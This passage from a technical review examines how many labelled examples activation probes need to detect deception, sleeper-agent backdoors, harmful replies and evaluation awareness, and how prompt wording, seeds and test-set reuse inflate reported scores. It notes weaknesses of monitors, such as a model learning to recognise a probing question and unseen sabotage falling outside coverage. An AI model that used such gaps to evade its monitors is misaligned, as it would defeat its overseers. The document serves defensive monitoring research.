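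Prompted probing was generally the most data-efficient method, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. In the Gaussian model, this would mean a larger δ. The accuracy of the estimated direction depends on *n*δ², so if δ doubled, a quarter as many examples would give the same accuracy.

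The same question also provides a baseline that needs no labels, which is how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No". With enough training data, all the main probing methods beat this baseline, by a wide margin on false answers. A detector trained on only a few examples has less of an advantage, so a report on one needs to include the baseline. The baseline was probably weaker than it could have been, since the researchers put little effort into the question's wording and did not let the model reason before answering.

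Tillman and Mossing also tried putting the labelled examples into the prompt. Adding between 1 and 32 examples didn't help, and on harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse. The prompts may have been too long, since the passages often ran to hundreds of tokens, or the examples may have given the model little new information. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that better prompts or other datasets might change this result. Yang and colleagues' monitors mostly traded one type of error for another when given examples, which is another reason not to expect much from this method.

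Prompted probing has two drawbacks. The model has to process each text a second time, and the question reveals that someone is checking. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model could learn to cooperate with its own unsafe outputs when it sees such a question. An ordinary probe avoids both drawbacks because it only reads activations the model has already produced.

Another way to try to reduce the number of labels needed is to change how the data is represented. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, almost all of them zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If one feature already stood for the property of interest, a few examples should be enough to find it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding probes on such features to the probes a researcher could choose from improved results, using 20 training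 sizes from 2 to 1,024. Averaged over the 113 datasets, results did not improve at any size. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average, so the study is very unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

Tillman and Mossing got better results from sparse autoencoders on most of their tasks by pooling each feature, taking its highest value across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues also found an advantage from pooling, but much of it came from comparing against ordinary probes that used only the last token. Probes on pooled features beat those on 19.6% of datasets, and on 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use all tokens.

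### Why some concepts need more examples

None of these techniques explains why one property needs ten examples and another several hundred. Checkervarty studied this question with three probes. The "high-stakes" probe detects situations in which a mistake could do serious damage, the "harmful" probe detects replies that could hurt a person, and the "instruction" probe detects whether a reply did what the user asked. Four language models wrote the training conversations. At each of seven training sizes from 10 to 590 examples, Checkervarty usually trained on eight different samples of these conversations. The test data consisted of 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations.

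The table shows results for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT when the prompt used to generate the training data described the kinds of conversation in the test. Each range covers the four models that generated the data.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with 10 examples | 0.78–0.82 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.57–0.62 |
| AUROC with 80 examples | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.60–0.80 |
| AUROC with 590 examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |

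To compare curves that start and end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*m*/*n*)^*k*)

Here *A*(*n*) is the AUROC with *n* examples, *L* is the level where the curve starts, *U* is the level it approaches and *k* sets how steeply it climbs. The half-gain size, *m*, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain, because the fraction equals one half when *n* = *m*. The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction.

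A detector may need many more examples than the half-gain size, *m*, to perform well enough. For example, if the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.9 along a curve with *k* = 1 and *m* = 22, it is 0.70 with 22 examples and 0.81 with 80, and reaching 90% of the gain takes 198. If *m* is 164 instead, the AUROC is only 0.63 with 80 examples, and reaching 90% of the gain takes 1,476.

Individual estimates of *m* are also rough. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for *m* spanned more than a factor of ten. The median of 164 leaves out the worst failures, because 68 of the 492 curves were too flat to have a half-gain size. Of those 68, 49 were instruction probes that never got beyond chance.

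The difference may be because following an instruction is a harder concept to learn. Checkervarty tested this by dividing each concept into kinds, one for each evaluation set. For instruction following, the kinds included refusing a harmless question, answering an earlier question instead of the latest one, contradicting a document the user supplied, and exaggerating what a text said. For each kind, Checkervarty compared probes trained on only that kind, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except that one.

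| Median on synthetic data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size of the mixture, as a multiple of own kind | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the own kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Within a single kind, the three concepts needed similar numbers of examples. They differed in how much examples of one kind improved the probe on other kinds, which Checkervarty calls coverage. In the synthetic high-stakes data, an example from the mixture helped with doctor–patient dialogues at least as much as an example of such a dialogue did. For tool-using agents, the high-stakes kind that the others covered least well, about 2.4 examples from the mixture helped as much as one example of that kind. For instruction, it took about five examples from the mixture to help as much as one of the right kind. On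 real conversations, a probe trained on refusals was close to chance on every other kind of failure to follow instructions. By the paper's calculation, coverage explains 79% of the difference between instruction's half-gain size and those of the other concepts on synthetic data, and 66% on real data.

The number of kinds doesn't explain the result, though the instruction test had six and the others had four. The four high-stakes kinds range from chatbot conversations to surgical notes and look as different from each other as the instruction kinds do, yet a probe trained on examples of one still worked on the rest.

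A researcher can estimate coverage without any deployment data by training a probe on one kind and measuring its AUROC, *T*, on the others. With *K* kinds, Checkervarty's rule of thumb for the multiple in the table is

1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

The multiple is 1 if one kind transfers perfectly to the others (*T* = 1) and *K* if it does not transfer at all (*T* = 0.5). On real instruction data *T* was 0.59, which gives a multiple of 5.1. The half-gain size for one kind was 17, so the rule predicts 87 for the mixture, and the measured value was 75. The rule's predictions were within a factor of two of the measured values on 12 of 14 evaluation sets with real data, but on only 8 of 13 with synthetic data.

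The argument rests on three concepts, which do not include deception or sabotage. To use the rule, someone also has to list the kinds. This is feasible for failures to follow instructions, because many have been recorded. For a form of sabotage that nobody has yet seen, the list will lack the kinds that matter most, and nobody can use *T* to identify them.

### More of the same or something new

Coverage also helps explain why Liu and colleagues did about as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Average accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of task types in the training collection, up to 14, while more examples from datasets already in it added little new information. They suggested instead that linear probes need little data.

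Accuracy levelled off after a few examples per dataset, but not at a high level. The logistic-regression probe was right 69% of the time on types of task absent from training, and 79% of the time when the training data included the test datasets' own training examples. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA reached 82% on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, below the 63% achieved by asking the model whether each answer was correct.

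A small number of examples from the target data also improved high-stakes probes that already had a lot of training data from other sources. In a summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that probes trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on real-world datasets. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Even with 256 target examples, probes trained on both sources did better than probes trained on the target examples alone.

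Checkervarty used four of the same datasets. Its high-stakes probes reached 0.84 to 0.90 with 590 synthetic examples from a prompt that did not describe the test. The comparison is loose because the two studies probed different models and did not use identical tests, but it suggests that going from hundreds to thousands of synthetic examples improves results only slightly. A few dozen examples from the right source can improve results more.

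The best probe design also depends on the number of examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe that averages the activations over all tokens did best on small training sets. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token outperformed it only once they had enough data. A design chosen from results on thousands of examples may therefore not be the best one for ten.

### When a flat curve means "enough"

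If a learning curve stops rising, it is tempting to conclude that the detector has enough training data. The Gaussian model shows why this may be wrong. Suppose the training texts are of one kind and the test texts of another, and the line between the two classes in the test data is at an angle φ to the corresponding line in the training data. More examples remove sampling error, but they do not change φ. In many dimensions the AUROC becomes approximately

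Φ( (δ cos φ / √2) / √(1 + 2*d*/(*n*δ²)) )

With δ = 4 and *d* = 100, as before, the expected curves are these:

| Examples per class | Test of the same kind (φ = 0°) | Test of another kind (φ = 60°) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Both curves are nearly flat after 50 examples per class. A researcher who tests only on the same kind of text would see the first curve and conclude that 50 examples are enough, even though the detector will never exceed 0.92 on the other kind. The researcher could not detect this limit from the shape of the curve, because *n* appears only in the term for sampling error.

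Checkervarty's results include a curve that levelled off too low. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the training data from a general description of harmful replies, the probe's AUROC was 0.87 with 30 examples and 0.89 with 590. A probe trained on data from the evaluation sets reached at least 0.98. More examples from the same prompt would have done little to close that gap, which can be seen only by comparing the two probes.

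A curve can also be flat because learning has not yet begun. With GPT-OSS-120B as the writer and a general prompt, the instruction probe's AUROC was 0.55 with 10 examples and 0.56 with 110, but it reached 0.67 with 590 and was still rising. Someone who stopped at 110 examples might have concluded that the activations did not contain the property.

The measured benefit of adding examples also depends on the metric. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty task with 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.007 but raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.041. When AUROC is near its maximum, it can rise only slightly, but the recall that a monitor depends on can still improve.

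A flat curve is good evidence that a detector has enough training examples if the test data come from a different source than the training data and include the kinds of cases the detector will meet. The score should also be close to that of a probe trained on the target data, and adding a few dozen target examples should not raise it much. Anthropic's sleeper-agent result meets the condition about sources, because the coding prompts in the test looked nothing like the training questions. Scores were nearly the same with one training question as with 50, which therefore supports the claim that one pair was enough for those models.

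If the test set is held out from the same collection as the training set, a flat curve shows only that the detector has learned that collection. The curve is even less informative for someone with only ten positives, who can plot it from one to eight training positives by holding back two for testing. Recall on two positives can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a curve that looks flat could hide large changes in the detector's true recall.

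## How much depends on which examples are chosen

A learning curve averaged over many training draws hides how much the results varied between draws, and that variation can be large. For Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes on two models, the prompt pair used to create the positive and negative examples accounted for more of the variation in scores than everything else combined.

### Two thousand deception probes

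Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo Research's pair of instructions, to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, as their default. In their main setup, they ignored the last five tokens of each statement. A training text could then stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false, so the probe had to rely on how the instruction had changed the activations.

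Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the alternative prompt pairs. Each pair either targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment or forgery, or rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The researchers combined the pairs with 12 sets of training statements, five rules for choosing tokens and three layers. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained.

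| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares come from an analysis of variance, which splits the spread of a set of scores into parts. In this invented example, combining each of three prompt pairs with each of two sets of facts gives six probes.

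| AUROC | Facts 1 | Facts 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Pair B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pair C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The choice of prompt pair explains 96% of the variance in the six scores. The squared distances of the scores from the overall mean of 0.71 add up to 0.0418, and the sum is 0.0400 when each score is replaced with the mean for its prompt pair. Using the means for the two sets of facts instead gives 0.0006, or 1% of the variance. The remaining 3% comes from particular combinations, such as pair A doing better with the second set.

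If the three pairs had means of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 and nothing else changed, the prompt pair's share would fall to 18% and the facts' share would rise to 27%, even though the facts would matter as much as before. A share therefore depends on which options the researchers tried.

Natarajan and colleagues tested very different prompt pairs but only layers 20, 25 and 31. The choice of layer would probably have explained more of the variation if they had included very early layers, where Anthropic found the sleeper agent's two classes hard to tell apart. Each set of facts in Natarajan and colleagues' test held about 200 statements, so the 2.5% is the effect of swapping one large set for another. Swapping five facts for five others could have a larger effect.

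The prompt pair's share also mixes the effect of the type of deception a pair describes with the effect of its wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that when an analysis leaves out a source of variation, the other factors absorb its variance. The researchers could have separated the two effects by using several wordings for each type of deception.

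Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The variance shares are weak evidence for this. Every statement appears in both classes, so most of its effect cancels, and only the instruction differs between them. The prompt pair would account for the largest share of the variance even if the probes had learned something as shallow as the instruction's tone.

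### Choosing a prompt pair before and after seeing the results

With the default pair, the probe on Gemma 2 9B had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On the part of the MASK honesty benchmark that tests lies about world knowledge, its AUROC was 0.374, meaning it gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones more often than not. Training on a pair about giving the convenient answer instead of the true one raised the AUROC on that part to 0.697.

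In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with a pair about outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The activations held much more information than the default probe used. Probes trained on labelled examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although such probes can also learn cues specific to a dataset.

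A better prompt pair is only useful to someone who can pick it in advance. Choosing the pair with the best average score on 150 labelled validation cases, 50 from each of three datasets, gave a mean AUROC of 0.721 on the ten datasets. That score is achievable in practice, but only with 150 labelled cases from relevant sources, which a developer with a handful of positives does not have.

Picking the best deception-type pair separately for each dataset, after seeing the test results, gave a mean of 0.797. That figure is a ceiling, because picking pairs this way requires the labels that the detector is supposed to supply, and the highest of many scores is partly luck.

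To see how much of this was luck, the researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best of the 16 probes on one half and checked its rank on the other. That probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, and in the top three in 67%. So some prompt pairs do suit some datasets better. But these results are ranks, and the chosen probes' AUROC on the second half would have been a fairer estimate of their performance than 0.797.

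They also tested whether knowing the type of deception is enough to choose a pair. For each of the 16 types, they instructed the model, in new words, to deceive in that way. The matching probe beat the default on 12 types and was among the three best probes on eight. The instructions named the same behaviour as the probe's training pair, so these lies were easier to match to a probe than lies the model comes up with unprompted.

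### One wording is a sample of one

In psychology, the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which Herbert Clark described in 1973, is the mistake of treating one choice of wording as if it stood for all of them. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with two experimenters who compare nouns and verbs in a language task. Each picks a list of words and tests many people on it. One finds a significant difference in favour of nouns, and the other finds one in favour of verbs. Testing more people would only make each experimenter more certain about the list they chose.

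A prompt pair is like such a list, and the facts inserted under it are like the participants. Suppose the direction from each wording consists of a part that all wordings share, an offset specific to that wording, and noise from the particular facts. Averaging the directions from *k* wordings, with *n* facts under each, leaves an error variance of

σ²(wording)/*k* + σ²(facts)/(*kn*)

With one wording, extra facts shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

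In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured both kinds of error for probes of evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrote six texts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each pair. Across ten small models, directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.375. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly, so the second term in the formula was already close to zero.

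About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. If that shared part points the right way and the offsets specific to each wording are perpendicular to it, a direction from one pair has a cosine of √0.273, or 0.52, with the correct direction. In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, with the classes δ = 2 apart, this gives an AUROC of 0.77, and adding more tasks does not raise it. Averaging the directions from four independently worded pairs would raise the AUROC to 0.86, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.89. The maximum is 0.92.

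The choice of wording determined whether evaluation-awareness scores rose or fell with model size, a question on which researchers had disagreed. Across four Qwen2.5 models, 21 of Noël's 36 wording pairs gave a positive correlation between score and size and 15 gave a negative one, with values from −0.99 to +0.94. Noël also calculated how reliably the scores rank the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.541. These figures rest on only four models, and Noël notes that the size of the wording effect depends on the 36 pairs used.

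Other constructions give different results. Noël analysed another researcher's published contrast set, in which the items varied in form, and found that the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, so more items clearly help there. Anthropic's six questions about helpfulness or danger each gave an AUROC above 0.99 on the sleeper agent, so wording mattered little within that group. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained under differently worded explicit instructions had similar directions, but these mostly differed from the direction of a probe trained with no instruction.

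Different directions can also work equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) studied vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors made from the same samples with different types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. Low agreement between directions is therefore a warning, but only test scores can show whether the wording changes how well a detector works, as it did in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments.

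### Examples in a prompt

Language models that classify text from labelled examples in the prompt have the same problem, and researchers have studied it in them for longer. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2021 and 2022 in which the accuracy of GPT-3 and other models of the time shifted by tens of percentage points when only the order of the examples changed. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) found that the choice of examples was the most important random factor in this kind of classification, but that it mattered less as the number of examples grew.

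The typical effect in later models is smaller. Li and colleagues tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on models up to Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.3 percentage points when the set changed and 2.0 when the order changed. They could find a good order with about 250 labelled development examples, but that order did not carry over to another dataset.

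The accuracy of mid-2026 models can still depend heavily on which examples they are given. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) gave 19 models four labelled portraits and asked them to classify 198 others as real or AI-generated, repeating the test with five random sets of four. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 89.0%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but fell to 84.5% with one set. Claude Fable 5 had a similar average, 91.9%, but varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points against Sol's 4.0.

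Not all of this variation comes from the examples, because hosted models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kim and colleagues reran the same prompt on four of the June models. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers, compared with 11.4% when the examples changed, so most of its instability was ordinary noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers with the same prompt and 6.8% with new examples. Without such a rerun, a researcher would wrongly attribute all of the changes to the examples.

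The most troubling effect for a detector is a shift towards one answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard set of examples in the prompt, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and was right on 53.9% of cases, compared with 92.9% when it had no examples. This was one task and one prompt format, but a monitor that failed in the same way would flag nearly everything.

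The balance of labels among the examples can change how often a model accepts an answer. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% when its four examples were evenly split between accepted and rejected answers, and 86% when three of the four were accepted answers. Using three rejected answers instead had almost no effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and its mix of question types was also different.

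The same study shows how relying on a single draw of examples can mislead. When the answering model and the judge both saw one worked example, measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. The best draw appeared to raise accuracy by 16.1 points over using no example, but the average improvement was 5.9 points, which Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

Choosing examples that resemble the text under review can work better than choosing at random. In a content-moderation test, *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) measured recall on risky items at 95.7% with no examples, 90.9% with random examples and 98.8% with similar examples looked up for each item. The false positive rates were 6.4%, 4.4% and 7.1% respectively, so the random examples had made the model less likely to flag anything. But looking up similar examples requires a large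 labelled collection, which is missing for sabotage or strategic deception.

Some models depend on their examples much more than others do. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), on detecting defamatory posts, found that the effect of label balance depended heavily on label order in Qwen3.5 9B, but hardly at all in two Gemma 4 models. Models trained to reason before answering may depend on examples less. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), the first example per class improved the rank correlation with the correct reading levels by 0.080 when models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that equivalent rewordings of a safety policy changed GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. This is encouraging for written instructions, but the test did not vary any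 examples.

### Measuring the effect of the training draw

To find out how much a result depends on which training examples were chosen, a researcher has to repeat the whole process that produced them. If one person wrote a prompt pair and generated 400 texts from it, drawing a new random sample from those 400 repeats only the last step. It is better to have several people or models write their own pairs from a description of the behaviour, without seeing the test data. A writer who has seen the test data is likely to imitate it, and the results will then look better and more uniform than they should. The spread in results also reflects only the variation among the writers chosen. Noël's 36 pairs came from a single writer, as did Natarajan and colleagues' prompts, and each writer may have missed phrasings that others would use.

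Each training draw should share as few examples as possible with the others. Two draws of *n* examples from a pool of *N* have *n*²/*N* examples in common on average. For a quantity that is an average over the examples, such as the class means in a difference-of-means probe, the standard deviation between such draws is

√(1 − *n*/*N*)

times what it would be between fresh, independent draws. With eight examples from a pool of ten, two draws share 6.4 examples on average and the spread is only 45% of its true size. With eight from 800, the reduction is negligible.

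Repeating the draws many times does not fix this. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the usual way of testing image classifiers that learn from a few examples, which is to generate 600 small tasks from one dataset. With 840 texture images and 100 images per task, each image appeared in about 71 tasks on average. One classifier's mean accuracy had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52 percentage points. When no image could appear twice, there was only enough data for a few tasks, and the interval widened to ±4.50. The narrow interval only accounts for drawing new tasks from the same 840 images, while the wide one also accounts for drawing new images.

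Comparing two detectors takes less data if both train on the same draws of examples, because a draw that is bad for one is often bad for the other. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies on the same tasks. If both accuracies vary equally, this correlation makes the standard deviation of the difference between them about 43% smaller than with separate draws.

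A report should give the score for every draw of training examples, including the worst, because the average can be high even if one detector in ten fails. If a training method fails on 10% of draws, eight independent draws will include no failures 43% of the time, and it takes 29 draws to bring that below 5%. There is also a one in nine chance that the next draw will score worse than all eight.

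When researchers generate both training and test texts from instructions, they need to keep all the texts from a given wording on the same side of the split, so that they test the probe on new wordings. A random split puts texts from the same instruction on both sides. In Noël's data, directions from different tasks under the same wording were almost identical, so a random split would measure how well the probe recognises a wording it was trained on. Researchers can analyse the scores with a mixed-effects model, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes as the standard remedy for the fixed-effect fallacy. The model treats the wordings as a random sample and widens the confidence interval accordingly.

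Someone with ten real positives can draw only two non-overlapping sets of five, which is too few to estimate how much results vary between sets. They can still ask ten writers for a contrast pair each, train a probe on each pair, and score all ten probes on the real cases. If the probes' results differ widely, the result from any single pair depends heavily on who wrote it.

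## Random seeds, tuning and picking the best run

Even with the same training examples, a detector's score can change with the random starting weights and with the choice of layer, regularisation strength and stopping point. Papers often repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread in scores as an error bar. That bar covers only the variation caused by the seed, so it leaves out any increase in the score from trying many settings and keeping the best.

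### What a seed controls

The word "seed" can refer to at least four sources of randomness.

| The seed sets | The spread over seeds measures how much the score depends on |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | where training starts |
| Data order | the sequence in which training uses the examples |
| Data split | which examples land in the training and test sets |
| Sampled text | what a language model happened to write |

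One seed can control several sources of randomness. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment with synthetic spam, for example, each seed changes both the data split and the generated emails.

For an ordinary linear probe on fixed data, the initial weights and the data order should make almost no difference. Regularised logistic regression looks for the θ that minimises

loss(θ) = −Σ log(probability of the correct label) + λ‖θ‖²

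The sum over the training texts is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. The penalty λ‖θ‖² curves upwards in every direction, so the total has exactly one lowest point. Any solver that reaches this point returns the same θ, wherever it started.

Ten seeds of this kind therefore produce ten copies of one probe and an error bar of almost zero. In the earlier Gaussian example, a probe trained on one example per class has an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 in about two-thirds of training draws. Someone who drew an unlucky pair and ran ten seeds would get 0.70 ten times, with no sign that another pair could have given 0.85.

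A linear probe can still vary with its seed if training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and small training sets make this more likely. With ten texts in 3,584 dimensions, plain gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the ten training vectors. In the remaining directions, the weights keep their random starting values unless the penalty shrinks them, and these values add noise to the score of every new text. Starting the weights at zero avoids this problem.

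The linear probe trained by Kramár and colleagues did vary across random seeds. On public datasets, their probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Choosing the best of 100 seeds raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.014, more than for any other design. They blame training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Noticeable variation across seeds in a linear probe is therefore a reason to check how it was trained.

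### A hundred seeds per probe

The training loss of probes with hidden layers or learned attention has no single lowest point, so their starting weights can matter. To measure how much, Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs for detecting cyberattack requests with 100 random seeds, in work that Google DeepMind published in January 2026. For each design, they picked the seed with the lowest validation loss (their weighted mix of misses and false alarms) and measured its loss on separate test data.

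The chosen seed had a lower test loss than the median seed, by 0.008 on average across designs and by 0.003 for the median design. Two unstable designs accounted for more than two-thirds of the total reduction, and for one design the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median one. The simple linear probe's loss hardly varied between seeds, at 0.064 for the median seed and 0.061 for the best of the 100.

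A better design helped far more than choosing a seed, lowering the loss from 0.064 to 0.025. The paper describes both figures as results for median seeds, but its detailed results list 0.025 only for seeds chosen on validation data, and the lowest median is 0.027. Even with 0.027, the gain from design is about 12 times the median gain from choosing a seed.

The same comparison is less convincing on public datasets, because the worst design there was the badly trained linear probe. The reported gap in AUROC between the best and worst designs is 0.109, ten times the average gain from picking the best seed. If the best design is compared with ordinary logistic regression instead, the gap is about 0.03, or three times the gain from the best seed.

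For each cyberattack probe, the authors also found the seed that did best on the test data. Its loss was on average 0.021 lower than the median seed's, so a team that chose seeds on its test set would have reported almost three times the improvement gained by choosing them on validation data. Some of the difference is luck on the test set, but some may be real, because the validation data was of a different kind and may have favoured the wrong seeds.

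These probes were trained on 3,175 prompts, and their validation data included 8,283 harmless prompts and 483 attacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much seeds matter with ten training examples, and a team with ten positives has no comparable validation set for choosing among 100 seeds.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and changed only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Almost all the apparent differences in quality between runs came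 from which images happened to be in the test set.

Differences between runs were real, however, when training was unstable, as in the fine-tuning of the language model BERT-large, and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Safety detectors usually face such a shift, and all of Kramár and colleagues' test sets involved one. A lucky seed may therefore sometimes produce a better detector, but only new test data can show whether it has.

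### The best of ten equal detectors

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of ten layers, and all ten have a true AUROC of 0.85. The test set has 20 positives and 20 negatives. At that size, the standard error of each measured AUROC is about 0.06, so some probes will score above 0.90 and others below 0.80 by chance. If the researcher reports the best of *k* probes and their errors are independent, the expected score is roughly

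true AUROC + *e*(*k*) × standard error

where *e*(*k*) is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is 1.54. With the unrounded standard error of 0.062, the best score should be about 0.85 + 1.54 × 0.062, or 0.95. This is a little too high because a normal curve extends past 1 and an AUROC can't. A curve that respects the limit gives 0.93. Either way the researcher would announce an excellent layer when all the layers were equally good.

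The errors won't be independent if all the probes are tested on the same 40 texts. If the sample contains unusually easy negatives, they raise every probe's score and don't help any one probe beat the others. When the errors of any two probes have a correlation of ρ, the term added to the true AUROC is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table uses the curve that stays within the limit.

| Probes tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, ρ = 0.8 |
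|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Sharing a test set reduces only the inflation from choosing. An easy sample of texts still raises every score, including the winner's.

The correlation between models' errors is best known for image classifiers. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large image benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the inflation from picking the best score to 63% of what it would be with independent errors. Jordan's results imply a similar figure for reruns of a single model. The standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was 0.15 percentage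 points, about 65% of the 0.23 points expected if each run had been scored on a new test set.

Probes that read neighbouring layers probably make similar errors too, but probes trained on different prompt pairs may not, since Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of pair greatly changed scores.

Benchmarks with large test sets can remain reliable after heavy reuse. Mania and colleagues calculate that with 50,000 test images, researchers could test 257,397 models of typical accuracy and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. The calculation ignores the similarity between models, which would allow more. A test set of 40 texts is too small to measure even ten probes this reliably.

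If researchers fix all the models before seeing any scores, the possible error from picking the best one grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. If they use each score to decide what to try next, the possible error can grow much faster, in the worst case with the square root of the number of models. Automated searches use scores in this way. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. They believe that a large early drop in validation error came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the metric. The resulting designs did improve on the starting one in the test, but by less than in validation. Running several seeds per design reduced the problem.

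The standard protection is to make choices using one set of labelled data and report scores on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to pick one of 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data alone. A probe trains on four-fifths of the data and is scored on the rest, with each fifth taking a turn as the scored part. Both texts of a pair stay in the same fifth. The evaluation sets play no part in the choice, so it can't inflate the scores on them. With a handful of examples, though, the cross-validated scores may be too noisy to identify a good layer.

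### Labels outside the count

The usual way around this noise is to choose settings using additional labelled data. If the reported label count includes only the training examples, the detector seems to have needed far fewer labels than it did. This objection goes back to Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They reserved the term "true few-shot learning" for methods that make every choice using only the few examples provided, and argued that a method tuned on a large validation set should be compared with one that trains on all the same labels.

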